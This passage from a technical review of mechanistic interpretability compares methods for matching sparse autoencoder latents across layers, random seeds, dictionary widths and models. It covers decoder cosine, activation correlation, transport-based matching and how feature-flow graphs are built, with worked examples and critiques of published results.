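The groups "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ only in whether the attention match is active. As expected, their attention cosines differed significantly in 100% of tests. But their residual cosines also differed significantly in 67% of tests and their MLP cosines in 72%, even though the residual match was inactive in both groups and the MLP match was active in both. So the cosines vary with co-firing, but much of the variation has another source.

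The number of significant tests is also a poor measure of the size of the differences. If about 70 latents are active per token, 1,250 tokens provide almost 90,000 cases for each layer and collection, enough to make even small differences significant. The cases also aren't independent, because the weights fix a latent's cosines, so a latent that fires on ten tokens contributes the same cosines ten times.

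The test includes only tokens on which the later latent fires, so it ignores tokens where the earlier latent fires alone. This makes it closer to a test of necessity than of correlation. A very frequent earlier latent would often count as an active match by chance.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches have causal effects. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed an active match's contribution and checked whether the later latent stopped firing. Removing the match with the highest cosine worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, which is good evidence that the ranking by cosine is informative. But some of the effect is almost automatic, because a latent usually reads from a direction similar to the one it writes, so removing a vector along that direction lowers its activation.

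The difference between the two studies could come from the model, the dictionaries or the test. The model is probably not the main reason, because decoder directions can be useful in GPT-2. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) applied the cosine rule to GPT-2 in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, using dictionaries they had trained on its residual stream. A language model rated 66% of the matches between layers 5 and 6 as similar in meaning.

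The dictionaries may matter more, because Gemma Scope's shared random seed could make decoder directions at different layers more alike than they would otherwise be, as the previous section explained. The tests also set different standards. If cosines averaged 0.6 for latents whose match was active and 0.5 for the rest, Laptev and colleagues could find a highly significant difference, but the same scores might still be poor at identifying individual counterparts. Computing both scores for the same pairs of latents, in dictionaries with independent seeds, would help separate these explanations.

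### Causal links with low cosines

Droste and colleagues compared decoder cosine with the effects of removing latents. They looked for triples in which a "state" latent already in the residual stream and an "update" latent in the next layer's MLP output together lead to a "target" latent in the residual stream after that layer. Their main experiment studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using three TopK dictionaries with 33,024 latents each.

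They first ran 20 million tokens through the model and stored the 64 strongest latents per token. To find targets that the MLP affected, they encoded the residual stream after layer 8 with and without the MLP's output and compared the results. They then gave each triple an interaction score,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\text{std}(z)},$$

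where $z$ is the target's activation and the conditions mean that the state latent $s$, the update latent $u$, or both are active. Suppose the target averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.5 when $s$ is active, 0.6 when $u$ is active and 3 when both are. The numerator is $3 - 0.5 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 2$, which means that the combination matters far more than either latent alone.

Filtering reduced about 199 million candidate triples to 262,735. For each one, Droste and colleagues removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where it and the state latent were both active, then measured how much the target changed. They counted a change of at least two of the target's standard deviations as a strong effect, and found one in 38,125 triples (14.5%).

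In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's cosines with the state latent and the update latent were both below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. The target's cosine with the state latent was typically close to zero, and its cosine with the update latent was moderate.

High cosines were still a good sign of a strong effect. When the update latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of triples were strong, compared with 14.5% overall. But only about 6% of all strong triples had a cosine that high, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss most of them.

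Droste and colleagues explain how two latents can together make a third fire even though each has a low cosine with it. Each contribution moves the residual stream only part of the way towards the region where the target fires, but their sum reaches it. For example, suppose the state latent adds $(1,0,0)$ and the update latent adds $(0,1,0)$. The target reads and writes along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ and fires only if its reading exceeds 1. Each contribution alone gives a reading of 0.58, which is also its cosine with the target, but together they give 1.15.

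Activation correlation could miss the same link. Suppose a latent for legal text fires on 1,000 tokens and a latent for "evidence" fires on 100, and they share 40 of those tokens. A target latent for evidence in court fires only on those 40. If all activations are 0 or 1, the target's correlation is about 0.2 with the legal latent and 0.63 with the "evidence" latent, so neither would pass a threshold of 0.7. Both latents fire whenever the target does, so necessity is 1.0 for both and is a better way to look for such combinations. The study did not test activation matching, so its results don't show that it would have done better.

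A separate test supports the idea that existing latents influence what the MLP adds. Droste and colleagues removed the state latent in each of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update latents. The update latent changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of pairs.

The threshold of two standard deviations is low because sparse latents have small standard deviations. With 100 of 33,024 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If its value is 1 whenever it fires, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.055, so a drop of 11% in its activation counts as strong.

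The choice of triples also biases the comparison against decoder cosine. Cosine should match latents well when they pass through the layer unchanged, but the method leaves these out because it ranks triples by how much the MLP changes the target. One update latent can also appear in many triples with different state latents. The 88% figure therefore describes triples that involve a change by the MLP, and is weak evidence of how many persistent latents cosine would miss.

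A check on the larger model Gemma 3 4B, from layer 21 to layer 22, gave a weaker result. To limit computation, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples out of 231,198, and found 12,139 with strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. When they instead ranked triples by the cosine between update latent and target, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the strong ones, compared with only 13.8% when they used the state latent's cosine.

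### Nearby and distant layers in Gemma 2 9B

Another study suggests that decoder similarity corresponds less closely to causal influence as the distance between layers grows. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a passage supplied to a model contradicts what the model learned in training. It looks for latents that could steer the model towards the passage, where steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream.

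In Gemma 2 9B, one latent at layer 28 had an especially strong effect. Zhang and colleagues searched other layers for the latents with the most similar decoder directions and steered with each one separately. Those in adjacent layers had high cosine similarities with the layer 28 latent, and both the similarities and the steering effects tended to decline with distance. They conclude that the similar latents work by adding the layer 28 latent's direction directly to the residual stream.

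Adding the layer 28 latent's own direction at earlier layers also worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. This suggests that the direction keeps its meaning across those layers. The cosines may be low further away because the model has not yet computed this signal, rather than because the residual stream's coordinates have changed.

Zhang and colleagues also selected latents by correlation. At more distant layers, the selected latents had different directions from the layer 28 latent but could still lead to its activation, through what the paper describes as more complex computation. One latent at layer 24 steered the model well. It mostly reduced attention to the correct answer at the next layer but increased it at a later one, as would happen if it worked by activating other latents in between.

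Zhang and colleagues use "correlation" differently from the rest of this report. They measured the mutual information between a latent's activation at the last token of the prompt and whether the model's answer followed the passage, rather than correlating latents with each other. Their study shows that latents with dissimilar directions can be causally linked, but it does not test whether activation matching would find those links. Its detailed comparison of cosines also covers only one latent and one kind of behaviour.

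### Matching by the hidden states where latents fire

Activation correlation gives two latents a low score if they fire on different tokens, even when those tokens have much the same meaning to the model. Cao and colleagues relax this requirement by representing each latent by the hidden states on which it fires most strongly. A hidden state is the model's activation vector at one token and layer. The method has four steps:

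1. For each latent, select the $K$ tokens with its highest activations.
2. Give each token a weight proportional to the latent's activation there, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Look up the hidden state of each token at the target layer. Both latents use this layer, whichever layers they come from, so all the vectors belong to the same space.
4. Calculate the lowest cost of turning one weighted set of hidden states into the other, and match each latent to the one with the lowest cost.

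The cost in the last step is a Wasserstein distance,

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(x_p, x_q),$$

where $x_p$ and $x_q$ are hidden states on which latents $i$ and $j$ fire, $c$ is the distance between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. Suvorikova and colleagues also use optimal transport, but they move weight between the latents of two dictionaries. Here the weight moves between tokens, and each pair of latents has its own transport problem.

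Two latents that fire on different tokens can have a small distance if the hidden states are similar. The two bracket latents from the start of this section would have a distance of exactly zero, because they fire on the same tokens with the same strength. The method therefore can't distinguish latents that differ only in their decoder vectors. Since it uses only the strongest activations, it can also miss differences in weaker ones.

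Cao and colleagues compared their method with the cosine rule and with SAE Match. They sampled 100 pairs for each comparison. A language model described each latent from the tokens that activated it, then judged whether the two descriptions were similar. The percentages of pairs judged similar were:

| Model and layers | Hidden-state transport | Cosine rule | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
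| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

For neighbouring layers of GPT-2, the transport method and the cosine rule score too closely to tell which is better. The paper's error margins of about 2 percentage points cover only the variation across five repeats of the language model's ratings. Sampling just 100 pairs adds a standard error of nearly 5 points to each score, although using the same sample for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

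The differences are much larger for Gemma 2 2B, but its dictionaries describe MLP outputs, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream. An MLP output is a single update and does not carry earlier vectors forward, so there is less reason for decoder directions to persist. The better results on Gemma may be due more to the location of the dictionaries than to the model.

The scoring also favours the transport method, because both the method and the descriptions rely on the tokens that activate a latent most strongly. Tests that replaced latents with their matches showed much smaller differences. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the explained variance was 0.7196 with the transport method and 0.7181 with the cosine rule, and the model's prediction loss was slightly lower with the cosine rule.

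In another test, Cao and colleagues matched latents within a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, which rules out differences between layers as an explanation. They recorded each latent's activations on 100 additions of two single-digit numbers, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. A latent for "the first number is 5" fires on one row of the grid. Volunteers compared these patterns without knowing which method had chosen each match, and ranked the transport method well above the decoder methods.

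The main comparison of matching methods does not include plain activation correlation. In the addition test, correlating the two grids might have worked just as well, because the volunteers judged matches by the patterns in those grids. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from comparing hidden states and how much from using activations at all.

### Choosing a method

Decoder cosine is a reasonable first choice for finding latents that pass from one residual-stream layer to the next with little change. It also works for latents that fire too rarely to give a reliable correlation. The case for it is weaker for distant layers and for MLP outputs.

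Activation correlation is better for testing whether two latents detect the same thing, particularly when they come from distant layers or different models. Comparing hidden states may be more suitable for finding latents that respond to similar contexts without firing on exactly the same tokens.

Neither score is enough to show that two latents have the same effect on the model's output. Low activation similarity can help rule pairs out if the assumptions behind the causal factorisation hold, but confirming an effect requires an intervention. Researchers can investigate how a new latent arises by using necessity to look for combinations of earlier latents, then removing those latents to test the link.

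If two latents have a high decoder cosine but a low activation correlation, they may split one feature between them, with one firing on French in recipes and the other on French in contracts. Examining the tokens where only one latent fires can help check this. If the cosine is low but the correlation is high, the model may have moved a signal to a new direction, or two different features may occur on the same tokens. Telling these apart usually requires removing each latent and comparing the effects.

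## Matching across random seeds and dictionary widths

Comparing dictionaries for the same layer of the same model shows how often matching fails when nothing in the model has changed. Published failure rates run from 6% to 70%. Some of that range comes from real differences between the dictionaries, and some from different definitions of a match.

### How many latents recur

In an early comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds on the same data, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the MLP activations of each. For every latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second with the highest activation correlation. The median of these correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. Because both the transformers and the dictionaries differed, a low correlation could come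 from either.

Bricken and colleagues also checked whether latents with similar activations have similar effects, by correlating how much each latent raises or lowers the score of every candidate next token. Two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but an effect correlation of only 0.23. Most of the disagreement came from small effects on tokens that were probably implausible in context. When they weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, the results agreed closely with activation correlation. This is good evidence for activation matching in one-layer models, where a latent acts almost directly on the output.

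Four later studies kept the model fixed, trained several dictionaries on the same activations, and compared the dictionaries' weights rather than their latents' activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights, keeping even the order of the training data the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width as a check on their study of different widths. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, enough to estimate how reliably each latent recurs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal, and measured it for several types of autoencoder.

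| Study | Model and location | Dictionaries | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 latents, TopK | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,072 latents | As above | 30% of latents |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | Equal widths, ReLU with L1 | Best decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% of latents |
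| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 latents, TopK | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 latents, TopK | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching, no threshold | 0.80 |

The last figure is an average rather than a share. For decoder directions of length one, it is

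$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\,d^A_j\cdot d^B_{\pi(j)}\big|.$$

Although the name stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient", the score doesn't use activations to measure correlation. It is an average of cosines, so a value of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. The average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.33. For each type of autoencoder, Song and colleagues selected the training settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

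Differences in how the dictionaries were built and trained explain much of the remaining spread. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds falls when a dictionary has more latents or more active latents per token, and rises with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, which probably explains a good part of the 94%.

As more dictionaries are trained, the share of latents without a counterpart falls slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that reaches zero.

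### Latents that fail to match

Rare latents recur less reliably than common ones. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, matched pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, while those that fired more than 26,700 times averaged 0.96. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of their latents were stable and 10% unstable. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. But rarity can't fully explain why some latents don't recur, because Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fire more often than latents present in all nine dictionaries.

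Unstable latents often respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. But some unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One in Pythia-160M responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responds to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two have an average cosine similarity of 0.10.

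Individual unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, more than enough to offset the unstable latents' lower firing rates. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

Two dictionaries can also represent the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose some part of the activation vector can point anywhere in a plane. Three latents with decoder directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any vector in that plane with at most two of them active. So can three latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from the nearest direction in the other set, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latents would match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets represent the same plane.

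Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other dictionaries well. In a simulation, they placed 80 features in generic directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a shared plane. Dictionaries from different seeds almost always recovered the 80 individually, but the latents for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that this ambiguity is enough to make latents unstable. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the unstable latents span much more than a plane. Their effective dimension is roughly 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents.

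Recurrence reflects something about the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, so a convincing description doesn't remove the need to check a second seed.

### Consistency as a training goal

Song and colleagues argue that unstable dictionaries waste effort, because researchers have to interpret the latents again after every training run. They also give a theoretical reason to expect that consistency is achievable. Suppose that each activation vector is an exact combination of at most $k$ dictionary directions, and that no two such combinations produce the same vector. A suitable set of

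$$n = k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

examples then determines the whole dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its latents.

The theorem's conditions are far from those met in practice. Even for 16 latents and $k=3$, its formula gives 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues ran a simulation of that size with only 50,000 random examples, and TopK dictionaries still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU dictionaries, so the theorem does not directly explain the good TopK result.

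Performance also dropped when the dictionary had the wrong width. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the dictionaries matched the true features at 0.95 but each other at 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature, and separate runs learned different ones, so two dictionaries can both be accurate and still contain different latents.

On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues again found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, which conflicts with the two studies that found L1 dictionaries more reproducible. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured 0.3% unstable latents for an L1 dictionary with about 62 active latents per token, and 9.8% for a TopK dictionary with 64. However, the TopK dictionary explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for the L1 dictionary. The L1 dictionaries on Pythia also had more latents that almost never fire, which may have lowered their average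 cosine. No type of autoencoder is clearly the most consistent under every measure.

Autoencoders can also be trained directly to agree with each other. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several autoencoders in parallel and penalized differences between their decoder directions. They also restarted autoencoders that had too many inactive latents. The method reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 small by up to 21%.

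They rewarded agreement because of results on simulated data with 512 known features. Without the penalty, the more similar a latent was across two dictionaries, the more similar it tended to be to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But one cluster of rarely active latents agreed across dictionaries and resembled no true feature. Recurrence across seeds is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that a latent captures a feature, and it is weaker evidence when training rewards it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) likewise caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, a later version of their paper, that consistent dictionaries can lead to plausible but wrong explanations.

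Gerasimov and colleagues instead selected stable latents after training. They pooled latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

### The effect of the evaluation text

Suvorikova and colleagues tested how much the choice of text affects activation comparisons by applying their transport method to the five 64-latent dictionaries for TinyStories-1M. They kept the dictionaries fixed and compared them on 768 story excerpts about animals and 768 about family.

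The average transport cost between dictionaries was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family stories. The difference of 0.026 is small but clear (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030). With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of dictionaries looked less alike on family stories than on animal stories. About 64% of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. When all latents were weighted equally, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

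This result did not carry over to larger models. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents per dictionary, the confidence intervals for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M all included zero. A small overall difference can still result from larger changes that offset each other. In an earlier run on GPT-2 with five seeds, the changes in energy and co-firing partly cancelled out.

Latents with little energy accounted for a large part of the disagreement between seeds in these models. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked each dictionary's latents by energy on separate text and divided them into groups holding about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total energy. Across the three models and two widths (3,072 and 6,144), the strongest group accounted for 16% to 29% of the transport cost, and the weakest group for 28% to 40%. A share such as 42% counts weak and strong latents equally, so it can make two dictionaries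 seem more different than their reconstructions are.

Latents that clearly correspond may not be equivalent. In TinyStories-1M, two latents from different seeds both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the transport plan sent 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no match would not show.

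### The effect of training data

Dictionaries trained on less data can reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary of the same type and width trained on 500 million. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately with the Hungarian algorithm, then calculated how often a latent had the same partner in both matchings, and how often it also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both.

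| Dictionary type | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder assignments for BatchTopK agreed on two thirds of the latents, but hardly any of these pairs were close. The average decoder cosine was 0.45. By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but the share of strongly aligned latents was still rising.

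Shared starting weights may partly explain why the two assignments agree on partners. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely with separate random starts, because the order of latents is arbitrary. One of these pairs, latent 2782 in both ReLU dictionaries, has an average cosine below 0.2. Its description is about the word "average" in one dictionary and mathematical formatting in the other. Both assignments may pick such a pair because its encoder and decoder vectors still partly reflect those shared weights. If so, the experiment probably understates how much two dictionaries would differ with less data and different seeds.

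More data does not eliminate seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

### Wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary can contain latents for material that a narrower one missed, as well as finer versions of latents the narrower one already has. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell the two apart. They insert a latent from the wider dictionary into the narrower one and see whether the reconstruction improves.

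Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the smaller dictionary fails to reconstruct. Adding a latent with activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one changes the squared error by

$$\|r - f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot r).$$

If $f = 4$, the error falls only when the missing part extends more than 2 units along $d$. The new latent therefore helps if more than half of its contribution is missing from the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. Otherwise, the stitched dictionary mostly represents the same information twice. Leask and colleagues call latents that reduce the average error "novel" and the others "reconstruction latents".

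Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary serves as a shortcut. For GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine below 0.7 usually reduced the error, and those above it usually increased it. For two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, the boundary was 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 would have labelled many redundant latents as new.

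When the dictionary for GPT-2 small was widened from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary (43%) fell below the threshold. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Only 6% of latents fell below 0.7 between dictionaries of equal width, so most of the 657 probably result from the greater width. This would be less clear for TopK dictionaries like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, where changing only the seed leaves about 25% of latents without a match.

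The other 879 latents all have a close neighbour among the 768 in the smaller dictionary. A one-to-one matching must leave at least 111 of them without a partner, although none is new by this test. Leask and colleagues instead link every pair with a cosine above the threshold and treat each connected group of latents as a unit. They then replace the group's latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents per token.

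These groups can be more complicated than one latent splitting into several. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with latents for three colours and three shapes. A larger dictionary can have nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", so that one latent fires instead of two. If the original directions are orthogonal and contribute equally, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, all 15 latents form one connected group, which no one-to-one matching can describe. Adding size as a third property would lower the cosines to 0.58, and the cosine rule would then count all the combined latents as novel, although they represent nothing new.

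To look for latents that combine broader components, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 components and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with "E". Many components closely resembled latents from a smaller dictionary trained on the model's activations.

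Bricken and colleagues had already found by comparing activations that latents both split and merge between widths. For each pair of latents, they calculated the uncentred correlation twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on those where the second fires, and kept the higher value. If all activations are 0 or 1, this value is the square root of the larger of necessity and sufficiency. Like necessity, it equals 1 for every part of a clean split, however small, but it is also high for almost any pair that includes a very frequent latent.

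In the one-layer model studied in "Towards Monosemanticity", a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover everything the original latent had.

Leask and colleagues compared latents across two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They found that decoder cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. This supports using decoder cosine in place of activation similarity to match close pairs in these dictionaries, but not for weaker links, such as those between a broad latent and its many narrow parts.

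### Different models

Matching latents across models by activation requires activations for the same pieces of text, which is difficult if the models use different tokenisers. One model may read a word as two tokens and another as three, so token number 500 is no longer the same text in both. Combining the activations within each word gives a common unit, but it makes latents for the beginning and end of a word appear to fire together. Models with a common tokeniser avoid the problem. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues used a common tokeniser for Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, and report that 99.98% of 12,288 Mamba latents align with a Pythia latent. But even the best pair fired together on less than half of the tokens where either latent fired. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues used Pearson correlation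 and also found most latents similar between the two architectures. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* pairs latents by activation correlation, then compares how each model arranges them relative to one another, and finds that the arrangement is similar across models.

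## Building feature-flow graphs through a model

Joining the matches between successive layers gives a feature-flow graph, with latents as nodes and matches as edges. Researchers can use it to follow a latent from early layers to late ones and look for places where several latents lead to one. Balcells and colleagues built graphs for GPT-2 small from activation statistics, and Laptev and colleagues built them for Gemma 2 2B from cosine similarities between decoder vectors.

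### From scores to a graph

The construction for GPT-2 small has five steps:

1. Take every latent in the 12 residual-stream dictionaries as a node, which gives 294,912 nodes.
2. Score every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. Latents in the same layer, or more than one layer apart, get no edge.
3. Set scores below 0.1 to zero, and apply a stricter threshold where the question calls for one, such as a Pearson correlation of 0.95 for passed-through latents.
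4. Chain the remaining edges. If an edge leads from latent A at layer 0 to latent B at layer 1, and another from B to latent C at layer 2, then A, B and C form a chain.
5. Run a community-detection algorithm, which groups latents that have strong edges among themselves.

The full graph is far too large to draw, so Balcells and colleagues display either a single community or only the latents active on the last token of a chosen prompt. In the second case, the edge scores still come from all 10 million tokens, so they show which of the active latents usually fire together and may have little to do with how the model processed that prompt.

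An edge can pass a score threshold only because the sample is small. Stecher and colleagues therefore resample the data many times when building their graph of four Pythia layers, and keep only the edges that survive in at least 80% of the resamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses a simpler filter, which discards latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. The paper then deletes any direct edge between two latents that a longer path already connects. This step is useful when edges can skip layers, but the GPT-2 graph has no such edges.

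### The "panic" chain

One chain in the GPT-2 graph follows latents that respond to the word "panic":

| Layer | Latent | Correlation with the next latent | Automatic description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | 0.97 | Panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 19235 | 0.99 | Intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 20272 | 0.99 | The word "panic" |
| 3 | 18762 | 0.99 | Fear or distress |
| 4 | 17895 | 0.98 | Urgency or crisis |
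| 5 | 21017 | 0.96 | The concept of panic |

The last value, 0.96, is the correlation with a latent at layer 6. All six latents probably fire on nearly the same tokens, and GPT-3.5 described them in different words. Latents with such different meanings would not correlate so closely, so the model is unlikely to be moving from panic to distress and then to crisis, even though the descriptions alone might suggest it.

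Balcells and colleagues found wrong descriptions by looking for pairs of latents with a high correlation but dissimilar descriptions, then reading the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly. One layer 0 latent responds to the letters "ria", but GPT-3.5 had described it as about a geographical location. Its layer 1 partner, with a correlation of 0.992, had the correct description. Another latent had been described as responding to names followed by a country or position, but it responds to "aur", as does its partner at the next layer, with a correlation of 0.998.

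We can't tell from the edge alone which of the two descriptions is wrong, so someone still has to read the tokens. The check also misses any mistake that both descriptions share. Balcells and colleagues give examples rather than an error rate, so it is unclear how many bad descriptions the method would find in a whole dictionary. A long chain should help, because a description is more suspect if it disagrees with five neighbours than with one.

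### How far a chain can drift

Every edge in a chain can be strong while its two ends are only weakly related. For two links with correlations $a$ and $b$, an online essay, *when is correlation transitive*, proves that the correlation between the ends is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Two links at 0.95 therefore guarantee only 0.805. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance*, describes the same problem in terms of distance. If the distance between two variables is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, the distance between the ends can be up to twice the sum of the distances along the way. Here the links have distances of 0.05 each, and the ends can be 0.195 apart, close to that limit of 0.20.

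Converting correlations to angles extends the calculation to longer chains. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred activation records, so a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2°. In the worst case, every link turns in the same direction and the angles add up, so four such links make 72.8° and the correlation between the first and last latents is only 0.30. Suvorikova and colleagues show that uncentred activation similarity and decoder similarity are also cosines, so they can fall in the same way along a chain.

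The worst case is rare if the links turn in unrelated directions. For randomly oriented records, the expected correlation between the ends is the product of the correlations along the chain:

| Links at 0.95 | Guaranteed correlation between the ends | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.77 |

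A gradual change of meaning could produce the worst case. Suppose the first latent fires only on "panic", and each successor fires a little less strongly on "panic" and a little more strongly on "crisis". If the two words are equally common, the activations on "panic" and "crisis" could be 1 and 0 for the first latent, then 0.95 and 0.31, 0.81 and 0.59, 0.58 and 0.81, and finally 0.30 and 0.96. Each latent closely resembles its neighbours, but the last fires mainly on "crisis".

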